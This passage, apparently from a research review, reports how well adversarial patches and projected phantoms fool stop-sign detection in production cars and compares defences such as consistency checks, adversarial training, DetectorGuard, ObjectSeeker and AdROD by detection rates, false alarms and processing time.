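| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
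| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

C1 resisted every attack, although it keeps a sign in memory only briefly after losing sight of it. Both successful attacks were against a car that does store signs in memory. Memory alone can't explain these results, because C1 should then have been the easiest car to fool. C1's detector may simply be unaffected by these patterns, leaving no errors for a memory to correct.

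The successes against C2 were hard to achieve because the car can memorise a sign from a one-second view. At 5 mph, it took about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, so the two patterns must have prevented any such detection on the whole approach, three times in a row. C2's stop-sign recognition therefore seems unusually vulnerable to them. Wang and colleagues speculate that manufacturers may take years to adopt newer detector designs, or may tune their systems to avoid false alarms, but couldn't check either idea from outside the system.

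The comparison includes only one car without the memory, so it doesn't rule out that the memory stopped some of the attacks on C2, C3 and C4. Testing the same detector with and without the memory would separate the memory's effect from the detector's, but an outside researcher can't switch the memory off in a production car.

The low speed also makes the result harder to interpret. At 5 mph a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, compared with just over two seconds at 30 mph. A car with spatial memorisation, which needs to detect the sign clearly only once, therefore had about six times as long to do so as it would at 30 mph. Some of the attacks that failed on the parking roof might work at normal speed, unless motion blur or the smaller number of frames made the patterns less effective.

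### Malicious use on public roads

None of these studies documents a malicious attack of this kind on a public road. In the Threatpost article from early 2020, the researchers said that nobody had yet encountered a phantom attack outside their experiments, but that statement doesn't cover later years. A phantom also leaves nothing behind at the roadside, so a driver whose car brakes for one might well blame the software.

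The newest of these tests, by Wang and colleagues, dates from February 2025 and used cars from model years 2023 and 2024. Manufacturers may have changed the sign recognition in those models since then, and the results don't show how later models would respond.

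## Defences tested against these attacks

The catalogue by Shen and colleagues includes eight defence papers, five of which concern camera object detection. Four of the five use a consistency check, which compares the detector's output with other information about the scene and raises an alert if the two don't match. The fifth trains the detector to withstand attacks.

A consistency check can detect that something is wrong without necessarily locating the hidden stop sign, so the car still needs a safe way to respond.

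### Checking the detector against other evidence

The catalogue's four checks use different evidence. Nassi and colleagues, who made a Tesla brake for a projected pedestrian, check whether a detected object fits its surroundings and reflects light as a real one would. Li and colleagues (2020) check only whether detected objects fit the driving scene. Liu and Park (2021) compare the objects found by a stereo camera with those found by lidar. Wang and colleagues developed a check on reflected light alongside their infrared attack.

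All of these checks rely on an attacker being unable to fool both sources of evidence in the same way. That is less safe to assume now that researchers have built objects that interfere with camera, lidar and radar together.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, describe a check that needs only one camera. It works as follows:

1. Run two models on the same frame: an object detector and an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object pixel by pixel.
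2. Pair a detection from one model with a detection from the other if they have the same label and overlap enough, for example with an intersection over union above 50%.
3. Calculate a consistency score from the number of pairs.
4. Raise an alert if the score is below a threshold.

If the models find *N*<sub>det</sub> and *N*<sub>seg</sub> objects and *n* pairs match, the score simplifies to

$$C = \frac{2n}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}$$

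For example, if the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight and six pairs match, the score is 12/18, or 0.67.

The researchers tested the check on 1,000 street photographs. With white-box access, they attacked one of the two models at a time, changing pixel values throughout each image by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best pairs of models had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.999. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a lower consistency score than a randomly chosen clean one. All 30 pairs had an AUC above 0.85.

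These attacks disrupted detections all over the image, which makes them easy to notice. A sticker that hides one stop sign is harder to notice. Suppose both models normally find the same 20 objects in a busy street, and the detector misses only the sign. The score falls from 1 to 38/39, or 0.97, which is still higher than the average of 0.91 that one pair of models scored on clean images. On an empty road with only two objects, the same miss would lower the score to 0.67.

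Chen, Monteuuis and Petit also drove a test vehicle towards a printed *ShapeShifter* stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found it, and the check raised an alert. The vehicle logged the alert but did not use it for driving.

### Training on attacked images

The remaining defence in the catalogue is a 2021 method by another group, also led by a researcher named Chen. It uses adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. In a common version, the program computes an attack on the current network, adjusts the weights so that the network gives the correct boxes despite the attack, and then computes a new attack on the adjusted network. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that solve

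$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

where *x* is an image, *y* its correct boxes and labels, δ the attacker's change and *L* the detector's training loss. The 2021 method is class-aware, meaning that it treats the loss for each object class separately.

Adversarial training doesn't slow the detector down once it is in the car, but it can make detection worse when there is no attack. Xiang and Mittal (2021) report in *DetectorGuard* that an earlier version of adversarial training lowered average precision by about 26% on one standard set of photographs.

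The protection can be narrow, as a test in *AdROD* shows. The researchers trained YOLO on stop signs with patches, then pasted patches on several kinds of object in stored images. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Object and patch | Ordinary YOLO | YOLO trained on attacked stop signs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, RP2 | 70.1% | 15.3% |
| Stop sign, SysAdv | 72.8% | 19.0% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 68.5% | 67.6% |
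| Person, square patch | 58.7% | 64.6% |
| Car, patch in a fixed place | 91.3% | 61.4% |

The training worked well for detecting stop signs, helped somewhat with cars and did not help with people. A manufacturer would therefore have to anticipate which objects an attacker might target. Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly here, with mean average precision dropping from 56.2% to 53.9%.

### Attacks designed to beat the defence

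A defence that stops existing attacks may fail once the attacker knows about it. *AdROD* tests SAC, a defence that looks for suspicious patches and removes them. SAC works best on square patches with fine detail. It reduced the success rate of a square patch on people from 58.7% to 12.4%, but a rectangular patch still succeeded 63.5% of the time, so an attacker who knew this would change the patch's shape.

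This is why security researchers expect an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Shen and colleagues found that only three of the eight defence papers had tried any form of it:

- Nassi and colleagues applied existing attack methods to their own checking model and found it hard to evade.
- Liu and Park attacked camera and lidar at the same time, and their check still worked.
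- Sun and colleagues, who defended lidar, designed attacks against the specific assumptions behind their defences, and these attacks failed.

Sun's approach is the most convincing of the three because it targets what is supposed to make the defence work. In each case, though, the people who designed the defence also designed the attack, and they had little incentive to keep trying until it succeeded.

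Chen, Monteuuis and Petit also tested an adaptive attack designed to mislead both models while making their wrong answers agree. It reduced the detector's mean average precision from 29.8 to 1.2 and the segmentation model's from 19.8 to 2.7. The average consistency score was 0.52, compared with 0.10 when the attack targeted only the detector. The AUC was still 0.95 in the hardest reported setting, so the check could usually distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

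However, this attack had to make two models produce the same errors across a whole image. To hide one stop sign, an attacker only has to make both models miss that sign, because their other detections would still match. The paper doesn't report a test of this simpler attack, which seems more relevant to road use.

### A guarantee against one patch

Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on certain objects, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. This guarantee does not depend on how hard researchers tried to break the defence.

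DetectorGuard was the first certified defence for object detectors against patches that hide objects. It runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that only estimates where objects are. Each feature in the second network depends on a small area of the image, 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can affect only a few features. For a patch *p* pixels wide, an area *r* pixels wide and a step of *s* pixels between neighbouring areas, the number of affected features in each direction is at most

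$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

With a step of 8 pixels, a 32-pixel patch can affect an area 8 features wide. The feature map of a 416 by 416 pixel image is 48 features wide, so most of it stays intact.

The second network also sets negative evidence to zero, so a patch can at most erase the evidence for an object in the affected area and can't cancel the evidence elsewhere. To certify an object, a program goes through every allowed patch position, erases the evidence the patch could reach and checks whether enough remains. If enough remains for every position, DetectorGuard will either detect at least part of the object or raise an alert because the second network found something that the detector missed.

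The main tests covered a single patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.6% of the image. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is a successor that hides one part of the image at a time, runs an ordinary detector on the rest and combines the results. Some of the hidden parts will contain the whole patch, wherever it is. The table gives the share of objects that each defence could certify. KITTI contains driving images, and COCO contains general photographs.

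| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard, KITTI, 0.6% patch | DetectorGuard, COCO, 1% patch | ObjectSeeker, COCO, 1% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 30.6% | 13.7% | 44.6% |
| Close to the object | 10.9% | 8.0% | 31.8% |
| On the object | 2.1% | 3.0% | 18.1% |

The last row is the most relevant to stickers on signs and patches on clothes, and in that case DetectorGuard could guarantee almost nothing on driving images. One reason is that 44.6% of the objects in KITTI are smaller than the patch, which could cover them completely. An object without a certificate isn't necessarily easy to hide, because the proof has to allow for the worst patch in the worst position.

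The guarantees also don't cover many of the attacks described earlier. They apply only to a single patch, which excludes laser stripes across the whole image and the pair of stickers that Eykholt's group put on a stop sign. DetectorGuard also doesn't guarantee that the label is right, so it doesn't rule out an attack that makes the detector label a stop sign as another sign.

### False alarms and processing time

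DetectorGuard lowered average precision by less than one percentage point. On KITTI, with YOLO v4 as the detector, it raised a false alert on 1.7% of clean images. At that rate, a camera system that processes 20 frames a second would produce a false alert about every three seconds on average, though the alerts would probably come in clusters because neighbouring frames look alike.

Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could hand control back to the driver after an alert. A driver would soon stop trusting a system that did this often, and a driverless car has no driver to take over. Waiting for several alerts in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real attack.

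The consistency check by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit involves the same compromise. They note that a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms and one of 0.2 would miss attacks, but they don't say how often a car would raise a false alarm at a suitable threshold. That rate can't be worked out from the AUC of 0.999, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

ObjectSeeker avoids the problem because it raises no alerts, but in *AdROD*'s tests it took 96.6 times as long as the plain detector. On the small onboard computer used there, plain YOLO processed 66.9 frames a second. If the same ratio applied, ObjectSeeker would need about 1.4 seconds per frame, during which a car at 30 mph travels 19 metres.

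DetectorGuard takes about 101 milliseconds per KITTI image on one graphics processor, compared with 56 for YOLO v4 alone. A second processor removes almost all of the extra time. The check by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit ran at 20 frames a second. According to Shen and colleagues, Liu and Park's check couldn't keep up with the camera and lidar.

### Detectors that change with every frame

AdROD, the defence the 2026 paper is named after, makes it hard for an attacker to know which detector to attack. A small network uses random numbers to generate slightly different versions of YOLO for each frame. Each version receives the image with its pixels rearranged within 4-by-4 blocks, in an order set by the same random numbers. A patch that fools one version is therefore less likely to fool the others.

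The defence worked better when it varied both the weights and the pixel order than when it varied only one. On stored images, a SysAdv patch succeeded 61.3% of the time when only the weights varied, 49.8% when only the pixel order varied and 19.5% when both did.

AdROD has two modes. AdROD-I runs ten versions of the detector on every frame and gives extra attention to possible objects on which their results differ, since a patch seldom affects all ten equally. This reduces the speed to 5.4 frames a second. AdROD-II normally runs only the plain detector and a tracker, and starts the other versions when a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames. It averaged 13.9 frames a second under attack and 68.7 otherwise. A false alarm in this mode mostly wastes computing time, which is much less dangerous than needless braking.

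The researchers assumed that the attacker might know everything except the random numbers. Their strongest adaptive attack computed a patch on the plain detector and two generated versions together. It succeeded 25.7% of the time against AdROD-I, compared with 19.5% for a patch computed on the plain detector alone. Trying to make the versions agree with one another didn't help.

Using ten generated versions instead of two lowered the success rate to 15.3%, but this is weaker evidence for the defence than it seems. The resulting patch hid the sign from the undefended detector only 22.2% of the time, so the optimisation had apparently failed to find a strong patch, and a better method might find a more effective one. These adaptive tests also covered only AdROD-I. The researchers acknowledge that AdROD-II never starts if a patch hides the sign from the moment it comes into view, because there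 is no track to lose.

On a private road, with a camera mounted on a vehicle, a printed SysAdv patch succeeded in 2.5% of frames against AdROD-I and 5.8% against AdROD-II. Both defences did much worse in a test on another vehicle, whose wider camera view made the sign appear smaller in the image. The attack succeeded in 22% to 31% of frames against AdROD-I and about 34% against AdROD-II in that test, compared with 72% to 76% without a defence. Before rounding, these percentages are consistent with samples of only about 30 frames for each of the two patches tested.

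These outdoor tests measured only whether the detector found the sign. In the simulated drives mentioned earlier, at 20 to 40 km/h, the car never missed a stop with AdROD-I. With AdROD-II it missed stops only at 40 km/h, and rarely. It missed more at that speed when the researchers slowed image processing to between 5 and 10 frames a second. Neither AdROD nor the consistency check by Chen, Monteuuis and Petit has controlled the brakes of a real car in a published test.
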